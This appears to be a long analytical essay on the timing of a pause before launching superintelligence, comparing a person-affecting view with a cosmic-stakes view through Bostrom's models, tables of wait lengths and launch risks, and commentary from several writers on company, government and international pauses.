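About 62 million people die each year. If the launch risk is 20%, an immediate launch has an 80% chance of saving the people who would die during a one-year pause, so the pause means about 50 million more deaths in expectation. To save that many existing people, the pause has to lower the launch risk by about 0.6 percentage points. On the cosmic-stakes view, the main drawback of a pause is background existential risk. If that risk is 0.1% a year, lowering the launch risk by 0.08 percentage points is enough to offset it.

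Amodei doesn't quantify his claim, but the effect wouldn't have to be large. A two-year delay that cut the launch risk from 20% to 18% would save about 160 million existing people in expectation and lose about 100 million.

A pause improves safety more at some times than at others. The next table uses Bostrom's main schedule, in which a burst of safety progress follows AGI's arrival and then fades. The table starts from a launch risk of 20% and uses real death rates and a background risk of 0.1% a year.

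| Pause once AGI exists | Launch risk afterwards | People alive now who die waiting | People alive now who reach a successful launch | Chance of a good long-run future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 0 | 6.4 billion | 80% |
| 3.6 months | 13.9% | 18 million | 6.9 billion | 86% |
| 1.3 years | 10.5% | 80 million | 7.1 billion | 89% |
| 6.3 years | 8.1% | 415 million | 6.9 billion | 91% |
| 33 years | 4.7% | 3.1 billion | 4.5 billion | 92% |

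A short, late pause suits both views. The best pause lasts 1.3 years for existing people and 33 years for the whole future, but the first 1.3 years bring more than three-quarters of what the longer pause could add to the chance of a good future.

This depends on a burst of safety progress that nobody has yet observed. If safety work instead advances by 10% a year throughout, the best waits are again 8.4 years for existing people and 29 years for the whole future. Amodei thinks useful study is already possible, and he calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". Pausing in 2023 made little sense to him. Studying the alignment of models then would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria, because they could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone very well.

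### A developer that spends its lead

If one company is ahead when AGI becomes possible, it can pause and use some of its lead for extra safety work. Bostrom finds this kind of pause relatively attractive. It needs no new regulator, and it ends by itself when a competitor catches up, so it is unlikely to become permanent. It is also short, because the leading company is at most a few months ahead.

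A pause of a few months could still be valuable, as the table shows, but the company risks letting a more reckless rival launch first. Suppose the rival's system has a 30% chance of killing everyone. A pause of 3.6 months lowers the risk from the company's own system by 6 points, but if the rival launches first, the risk is 16 points higher than if the pause goes to plan. The pause is worth it if the chance of losing the race is below about 37%. That figure is nearly the same on both views, since hardly anyone dies of other causes in so short a time.

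In *Three Points About AI Safety*, the economics blogger Nicholas Decker (2026) worries that AI companies will give up their lead too soon. He argues that caution sets a company back, so only a company that is ahead can be cautious. In his view, if the leaders stopped now, the trailing companies would catch up and everyone would take more risks. The AI company Mechanize sponsored the post, though Decker says his views are independent of it. His argument is a good reason for the leaders to delay a pause until it would improve safety more, but not a reason to rule one out.

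A lead can also be lost to theft, as Christiano, who recently joined OpenAI's board, argues in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. According to Patel's summary in *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano wants companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. Otherwise, China could steal a superintelligence while it was still developing, and the companies would be unable to slow down even if they saw their systems going wrong. On this argument, an early pause is worthwhile because it preserves the chance to pause again later.

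### A government moratorium

A government can stop every company in its territory for much longer than any company's lead would last. The two views begin to disagree about pauses of this length. In the table, extending the pause from 1.3 to 6.3 years lowers the launch risk by 2.4 percentage points, which would save about 190 million existing people. But about 335 million more existing people die during the longer pause, and an earlier launch would probably have saved 300 million of them. For the whole future, the extension lowers the launch risk by the same 2.4 points and adds about half a point of background risk.

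A government could allow deployment once a system met certain safety standards, instead of banning development outright. Bostrom thinks this might be better in theory, because the delay would last only as long as the danger, but he doubts that anyone could write precise enough criteria.

*What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) describes how far the United States was from either policy in September 2026. The industry had not agreed on whether "paced" development meant limiting capabilities, computing power or how companies divide their resources. Methods for checking compliance were still primitive. President Trump had shown no interest, Congress seemed unlikely to act in time, and some people argued that the president could use antitrust law to stop companies from coordinating. Without government backing, one large developer's refusal to join could leave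 the world facing almost as much risk as before.

Bostrom expects a moratorium designed by officials for practical reasons to be easier to end than one that comes from a mass movement against AI, because such a movement might stigmatize the idea of superintelligence itself.

### An international ban

A worldwide ban would leave no country where AI development could continue, so it is the most reliable way to gain time but also the pause most likely to last too long. Existing people would lose the most. The whole future would also be at greater risk, because the ban could become permanent and the system for enforcing it could become a global tyranny.

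Bostrom also describes a much more limited agreement. If American and Chinese projects were nearly level and both close to building dangerous systems, the two countries could suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors checked that their biggest AI centres were idle. This would be close to the short, late pause that suits both views.

China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's proposal as "fearmongering". *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper Global Times, quoted experts who saw both sides of the American debate as attempts to contain China. It also reported the view of Mike Johnson, Speaker of the US House of Representatives, that a moratorium would make America lose its competitive edge. Before a September meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping, experts told Fortune that the two were unlikely to agree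 on a slowdown, according to *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini, 2026).

Supporters of a deal answer that China's refusal may not last. Leicht and Singer think its position could change once its own companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their models. Goldstein and Salib argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that China will never accept an agreement that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to use threats to obtain a mutual one. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), the forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil agree that America should stop antagonising China if it will eventually need a treaty. It would be hard to do that while also following Goldstein and Salib's advice on threats.

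Preparing for a pause harms existing people far less than pausing does. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 473* that the research organisation RAND advises the United States to keep its options open, partly by developing emergency plans and technology to verify agreements. None of this delays a launch, so both views can support it. The verification technology would also make a short pause more credible, because each side could check that the other had stopped.

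### How a pause can backfire

Bostrom lists 14 ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm besides delaying AI's benefits. Some are mainly political. Badly designed rules might add paperwork without reducing risk, a recession might make countries more hostile to each other, and campaigning might radicalise some people and unite the industry against safety researchers.

The most direct danger of a pause is that the work moves elsewhere. If a moratorium in one country shifts the launch to developers whose system carries a 30% risk instead of 20%, the expected loss grows by 800 million existing lives and a tenth of the future's value. The moratorium might not even delay the launch. The refusals from Beijing and Washington make such a shift a serious worry for any pause that only some developers observe.

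A pause could also lead to a sudden jump in AI capabilities when it ends, if companies stop training new models but keep buying chips and improving algorithms. That would leave less time to learn from weaker systems. Bostrom warns that, in the extreme case, the pause might last until ordinary consumer hardware could run a superintelligence, and then nobody could control who built one.

In the LessWrong post *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (2026), wolajacy predicts almost the opposite. The post argues that AI progress depends on a wave of investment that would be hard to restart, and that a pause would probably frighten investors and cause an "AI winter", leaving only the slow improvement of computer chips. The two predictions are hard to combine, because an industry that has lost its investors doesn't stockpile the newest hardware. A pause would likely have one problem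 or the other, depending on whether investors expect it to end soon.

A ban that also covers chips and algorithms, as Yudkowsky and Soares propose, can prevent a stockpile of them, but it needs more surveillance and is harder to lift. Under Amodei's approach, the stockpile would be smaller because companies would keep training and testing new models, though more slowly.

If a pause exempted national security, AI development could move into military projects, which carry the risk of a coup discussed earlier. The move would not be difficult since, as Leicht and Singer note, American AI companies are already central partners in national security, despite a public dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Bostrom thinks an international prohibition with effective inspections might avoid this problem, because it would not have to exempt any country's military.

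He also worries that people who see no benefit from an early pause may refuse a later one, and that if a warning is ignored and no disaster follows, people may stop listening to those who gave it. The years since 2023 are mild evidence against the second worry. Developers ignored that year's calls for a pause and no catastrophe followed, yet by September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI were all calling for a slower pace.

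In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), Katja Grace writes that the stakes of regulating AI too much are "minuscule" compared with those of regulating it too little, and that badly aimed regulation will often just slow AI down. If the whole future counts, this is about right, because a year of unnecessary delay loses roughly a thousandth of the future's value. If only existing people count, whether she is right depends on the risk that launching AI kills everyone. The same delay would lose tens of millions of lives, which is small next to a 50% risk of killing eight billion people but comparable to a 1% risk.

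### A pause that never ends

A permanent ban is bad on both views, since existing people would lose their chance of much longer lives and humanity might stagnate. With the figures in the first table, a 1.3-year pause stops being worthwhile for existing people if its chance of becoming permanent is above about 10%. The limit is also about 10% on the cosmic-stakes view if a permanent ban would lose nearly all the future's value.

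Grace thinks a pause is unlikely to become permanent. She compares people who fear a permanent stop to a person on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames, in case they can never get warm again. She argues that if superintelligence would be so beneficial, people are unlikely to forget about it. wolajacy concludes instead that now may be the best chance humanity will ever have to develop it, and considers never developing it worse than a moderate existential risk.

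Grace's reply is more reassuring for people who care about the whole future than for those who care mainly about people alive today. If an AI winter lasted 30 years before development resumed, a background risk of 0.1% a year would cause humanity to lose about 3% of its expected future. But about a third of the people alive today would have died by then, including most of those now over 60.

### A ban from people who want superintelligence eventually

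Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to ban advanced AI worldwide, along with the computing infrastructure for it and research into better algorithms. Their proposed treaty has no end date, yet they appear to favour building superintelligence after what Bostrom presumes would be a very long delay. They suggest that a team of genetically engineered geniuses could help humanity do it safely.

*The Problem*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's introduction to the danger of AI, bases its case for a ban mostly on a forecast. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with roughly today's methods and understanding. They would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and they would be only moderately surprised if it were still two decades away.

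Anyone who puts the risk of launching now at 99% can support a long ban while counting only people alive today, because an immediate launch is worth much less to those people than the years they already have. At that risk, the best wait in Bostrom's basic model is about 35 years if safety work lowers the risk by 1% a year, and 58 years if it lowers it by 0.1%. With a 3% discount rate, the 35-year wait becomes 97 years, and most people alive today would not live to see a launch.

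The genetically engineered team would need at least a generation to grow up. Suppose a 30-year ban cuts the launch risk from 99% to 10%. A third of today's population dies in the meantime, but about 59% of people alive today live to see a successful launch, compared with 1% if the launch happens today. Under the same assumptions, the ban is better for existing people than an immediate launch whenever today's risk is above about 40%.

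Some prominent estimates are higher. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI leads to everyone's death at about 50%. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Christiano sees a 50% chance of disaster if developers go as fast as they can, though a disaster need not kill everyone. Bensinger and colleagues quote the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who has called 10% over 20 years a reasonable figure for governments and has also said he thinks the risk is above 50%.

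Someone who accepts a 50% estimate should prefer even this 30-year ban to an immediate launch, but most of the benefit would probably come sooner. If safety work lowers the risk by 10% a year, the best wait for existing people is 14.9 years. The case for a generation-long ban over a shorter pause depends on the belief that ordinary safety research will achieve very little until something else changes, such as the intelligence of the researchers.

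### What would make waiting cheaper

A pause costs existing people so much because they keep ageing. If medicine developed without superintelligence kept them alive, they could afford to wait.

Bostrom does not estimate how likely such medicine is, but he models what would happen if it arrived. In the most favourable version, the death rate falls to its post-launch level of 1 in 1,400 a year as soon as AGI exists. The table shows the best length for a pause starting at that moment, assuming the safety schedule used above and life twice as good after the launch.

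| Launch risk when AGI arrives | Death rate stays at 2.5%, 3% discount rate | Death rate collapses, 3% discount rate | Death rate collapses, 1.5% discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 5.1 years |
| 50% | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 14.9 years |
| 80% | 6.3 years | 18.0 years | 33.8 years |
| 95% | 6.3 years | 24.7 years | 41.2 years |

The pauses still end, even though almost nobody is dying, because safety progress in this schedule soon slows to 2% a year and impatient people still want the better life a launch would bring. Bostrom thinks it could be right to launch eventually even if people stopped dying altogether.

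Better medicine has a larger effect on the best wait before launch for people who don't discount the future and mainly want to live longer. With a 20% launch risk and steady safety progress of 10% a year, treatments that halved the death rate at every age would lengthen their best wait from 8.4 years to about 13, and treatments that cut it by 90% would lengthen the wait to about 27. On the cosmic-stakes view, the best wait in the same case is 29 years, so good enough anti-ageing medicine would remove most of the disagreement about when to launch.

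A long wait is less deadly if treatments that slow ageing are expected soon. If ageing were sure to slow by 90% within five years, as in Bostrom's example, a 50-year wait would carry about the same risk of death as 9.5 years does now, because five years would pass at the usual rate and 45 at a tenth of it.

Bostrom doubts that new treatments would spread quickly. This is a strong objection to relying on medicine during a pause of a year or two, but a much weaker one during a ban that lasts decades. A ban on all advanced AI might also stop the research that would produce the treatments. A late pause partly avoids this problem because developers could use a finished but confined system for medical research, if they could do so safely.

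Brain preservation means preserving people's brains when they die, in the hope that a later superintelligence can revive them. Someone preserved during a pause would lose the chance of revival only if the preservation or the launch failed. If half of those who died were certain to return after a successful launch, the best wait would lengthen about as much as it would if the death rate were halved. If only a tenth were preserved, each with a 10% chance of revival, the best wait would lengthen by less than a month.

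Nobody has revived a preserved human brain, so any estimate of the chance of revival is a guess. People who believe a reconstructed mind would be only a copy should put their own chance of surviving at zero. Still, preservation would not require a medical breakthrough before the launch, so it could be a fallback for people too old or ill to wait for anti-ageing treatments.

Both kinds of research matter to people who care most about the whole future. Every old or sick person who can expect to survive a pause has one less reason to oppose it, so funding longevity research could make a longer pause for safety work politically possible.

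## Giving weight to both views

Someone who finds both views partly convincing still has to choose one launch date. Suppose again that the launch risk is 20% today and falls by 10% a year. The best wait is then eight months on the existing-people view in Bostrom's basic model, or 8.4 years at real death rates, and 29 years on the cosmic-stakes view. Several methods for acting under moral uncertainty could be used to choose a date, but their results in this case differ by decades.

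### Maximising expected value across theories

One method handles uncertainty about moral theories like uncertainty about facts. For each option, you multiply the value each theory assigns to it by your credence in that theory (how likely you think it is to be true) and add up the results. You then choose the option with the highest total.

The calculation needs a common unit, so suppose a year of good life counts the same on both views. If only existing people count, a launch can give each of eight billion people at most 1,400 years, or about 11 trillion years in all. If everyone counts, 10^16 future lives of 70 years each add up to 7 × 10^17 years, about 60,000 times as much.

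Because the stakes are so unequal, the credence someone gives each view hardly affects how long they should wait. Someone who thinks the cosmic-stakes view has a 1% chance of being right should wait 28.8 years, two months less than someone who is certain of it. At a credence of one in 10,000, the wait is still 18 years. *It's good to create happy people*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that the future could contain 10^52 people. In that case, a credence of 10^-38 would be enough for a wait of 28.8 years, so no realistic amount of doubt about the cosmic-stakes view would change the decision.

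Even people who care a great deal about the far future find this kind of reasoning troubling. In the written debate *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025), the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill describes a happy, peaceful society that stays in our solar system for five billion years. Civilisation could spread to about 10^22 stars, so simply adding up welfare implies that this society achieves almost none of what is possible, and that it would be better to accept near-certain extinction for a one in 10^22 chance of filling all those stars with ideal societies. MacAskill finds this conclusion "wild". He is also reluctant to give up the solar-system society for a 90% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of the same society at 20 times the size.

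One possible solution is to put a ceiling on how good the future can be. If the whole future is worth at most as much as 1,400 years for everyone alive today, someone with equal credence in the two views should wait 6.6 years. If the ceiling is ten times higher, the wait is 21 years. MacAskill thinks ceilings have serious problems too, and says he has no theory he is happy with.

Existing people might also have more at stake than Bostrom's figure of 1,400 years. Reflective Disequilibrium's *Person-affecting views may be dominated* (2019) points out that technology could extend their lives enormously, or speed up their thinking so that they experience many years in each calendar year. But each would need about 90 million years of life to match the stakes of 10^16 future people.

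### A moral parliament

Another method is to imagine a parliament in which each theory has seats in proportion to your credence in it, and the delegates bargain over what to do. A theory doesn't get extra seats because it implies higher stakes. Bostrom told critics that the person-affecting perspective might be one caucus in such a parliament, but he didn't work out what the parliament would decide.

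The answer depends on how the delegates decide. Under simple majority rule, whichever view has more than half the seats gets its favourite date, so a credence of 51% has the same effect as certainty. Suppose instead that the delegates have to agree on a date, and that if they fail, a lottery picks one of the two favourite dates, giving each side a chance equal to its share of seats. John Nash's bargaining solution, a standard one, is to choose the date that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over what each expects from the lottery. The table applies this rule to the two timing models.

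| Credence in the cosmic-stakes view | Wait that maximises expected value | Bargained wait, 2.5% death rate | Bargained wait, real death rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 28.8 years | 1.6 years | 9.4 years |
| 10% | 29 years | 4 years | 12 years |
| 50% | 29 years | 11 years | 17 years |
| 90% | 29 years | 20 years | 24 years |

The methods give such different results mainly because of the common unit. One could instead rescale the two theories so that the difference in value between their two best dates is equally large under each theory. Maximising expected value with equal credences then gives a wait of about 11 years at the 2.5% death rate, the same as bargaining.

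Bargaining has a weakness too, because its result depends on what happens if talks fail. It seems odd for the right launch date to depend on an imaginary parliament's rules for deadlock. If failure meant an immediate launch, perhaps because companies were racing, delegates for existing people would have little reason to compromise. They would reject any wait longer than 16 months at the 2.5% death rate, or about 19 years at real death rates.

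Delegates in a parliament can also make trades across issues that could benefit both sides. For example, delegates for existing people might accept a longer wait in return for more longevity research and a guarantee that the pause will end.

### Giving up 10% of life expectancy

The reader who found the misprint in Bostrom's table also tested how much Bostrom's results depend on counting only existing people. The reader assumed that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations, then reprogrammed the basic model and moved each launch date later until life expectancy was 10% below its maximum.

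If the launch risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, people maximize their life expectancy, at 1,120 years, by waiting eight months. If they accept 10% less, or 1,008 years, they can wait about 11 years, by which time the risk has fallen to 6.3%. The same 10% sacrifice delays every launch date in Bostrom's table by at least four years, and many by 10 to 20. If people would give up half their life expectancy, every wait is at least 28 years, and they could still expect to live more than 550 years if the initial risk was 20% or less.

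The reader admits that the method is crude. It puts the whole sacrifice into delay, even when safety isn't improving and future generations therefore gain nothing from waiting. In the 20% case, giving up half of life expectancy means waiting 38 years, nine years longer than even the cosmic-stakes view recommends when the background risk is 0.1% a year.

A 10% sacrifice is also larger than it sounds. By the eleventh year, waiting another year shortens each person's life expectancy by about 17 years and raises the chance of a good long-run future by about 0.6 percentage points. To wait that long, a person would have to value humanity's future as much as about 3,000 extra years of their own life. Someone who valued it as much as 1,400 extra years would stop waiting after 6.6 years, having given up about 4% of their life expectancy.

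A little concern for the future makes a big difference. Giving up 1% of existing people's life expectancy extends the wait from eight months to 3.4 years, because waits close to the best one are nearly as good for them. At real death rates, giving up 10% allows a wait of 22 years.

### The dispute over analysing one view alone

Several critics objected to Bostrom publishing an analysis that leaves out future generations. Habryka complained that Bostrom's paper often states conclusions without mentioning that they depend on a person-affecting view. For example, Bostrom calls surgery the appropriate analogy for developing superintelligence without adding that this holds only on that view. Habryka thought the choice of moral framework largely determined the answer, so the paper should have shown how much its results changed with that choice. He considers the person-affecting view such a poor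 basis for public decisions that he compared it to the outlook of a sociopath who would kill anyone in the way of a goal.

Häggström calls Bostrom's statement of the paper's limits "a kind of deniability clause". He expects Bostrom to answer criticism by saying that he was only working out what one perspective implies, while others treat the results as advice. Häggström holds Bostrom responsible for choosing to study existing people now and leaving everyone else for later, since a misaligned superintelligence might arrive before the later work is done.

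Bostrom replied that if ethics is complicated, it may be necessary to examine one part at a time. He pointed out that his papers of 2001, 2003 and 2013 had mostly taken the impersonal perspective, which is even further from how governments make decisions, and asked whether Habryka would condemn those too. Habryka said he liked them and thought they came closer to good decision-making, and he recalled that at least some argued for their moral assumptions.

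The charge of concealment is weak, because the title of Bostrom's paper mentions existing people and the abstract states its person-affecting stance. The economics blog Marginal Revolution included that statement when it reprinted the abstract in February 2026. But many readers won't know what "person-affecting" means, and they are more likely to remember the phrase "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Kulveit predicted that people would quote the paper as vague support for acceleration. Bostrom agreed that this was plausible and said he had no particular talent for staying "on message".

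The wording of the introduction also differs between copies. In the version on Bostrom's website, it "becomes clear" that individual life expectancy is higher if superintelligence comes reasonably soon. In the LessWrong version, this only "becomes plausible".

Philosophers commonly study one moral view at a time, and this view deserves study because people do use the prospect of curing disease and ageing to justify building AI quickly. Habryka's request for a sensitivity test was still reasonable. The reader's calculation shows that a short test was possible and would have changed the impression the paper gives.

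Häggström was particularly worried that the paper would encourage Amodei to race ahead. Amodei instead called for a slower pace that September, so this fear, at least, has not come true so far.

### Does caution depend on future people?

People who urge caution about AI may mean that safety work deserves more money, that a short delay is worthwhile, or that even a moderate risk justifies decades of delay. The interests of existing people support these claims to very different degrees.

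The case for funding safety work doesn't depend on future generations. Lowering the launch risk by one in a million saves 8,000 people alive today in expectation. In the debate that Tremlett hosted, MacAskill used the official US value of about $10 million a life to calculate that a cut of 0.1 percentage points in the risk of a catastrophe that would kill all Americans is worth over $1 trillion to the United States alone.

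Two participants doubted that the $10 million figure could support this calculation. One thought it reflects a government's wish to avoid blame, and noted that far more money per life goes to air safety than to preventing disease. The other, Tremlett, argued that departments use the figure to compare much smaller investments, and that it makes little sense for anything else. These are good reasons not to treat $1 trillion as a budget. Yet even at $100,000 a life, a hundredth of the official figure, the same reduction in risk would be worth more than $30 billion.

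In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports much more spending to prevent nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters. They object that arguments from the far future would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive now, so a democratic government can't base its policy on those arguments. They think voters would accept a policy based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis, and that it would reduce existential risk by almost as much as one based on the far future.

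Short delays also serve existing people's interests if the risk is high enough and safety work is making progress. At real death rates, and if safety work lowers the risk by 10% a year, a delay is good for existing people when the launch risk is above about 6%. Bostrom's higher death rate raises that threshold to 18.6%.

This argument for delay is in one way more secure than the argument from the far future. *The standard case for delaying AI appears to rest on non-utilitarian assumptions* contrasts the danger from AI with that of an asteroid, which would kill everyone and also prevent any later civilisation. AIs that replaced us might have good lives, but only the cosmic-stakes view could count those lives as compensation for our deaths.

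Decades of delay at a moderate risk are much harder to justify if future people aren't counted. Extending the wait from 8.4 to 29 years would lower the launch risk from 8.3% to 0.9%. But about two billion people alive today would die during the extra 20 years, and average life expectancy would fall from about 1,200 years to 960. Existing people would have reason to accept the longer wait only if they cared a great deal about humanity's future, or if better medicine kept most of them alive until it ended.

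Critics of cosmic reasoning can fairly object that a government choosing the 29-year wait would be asking its citizens to give up a fifth of their life expectancy for people who may never exist. Those who favour such a wait should openly acknowledge this sacrifice rather than defend the wait as mainly benefiting people alive today.
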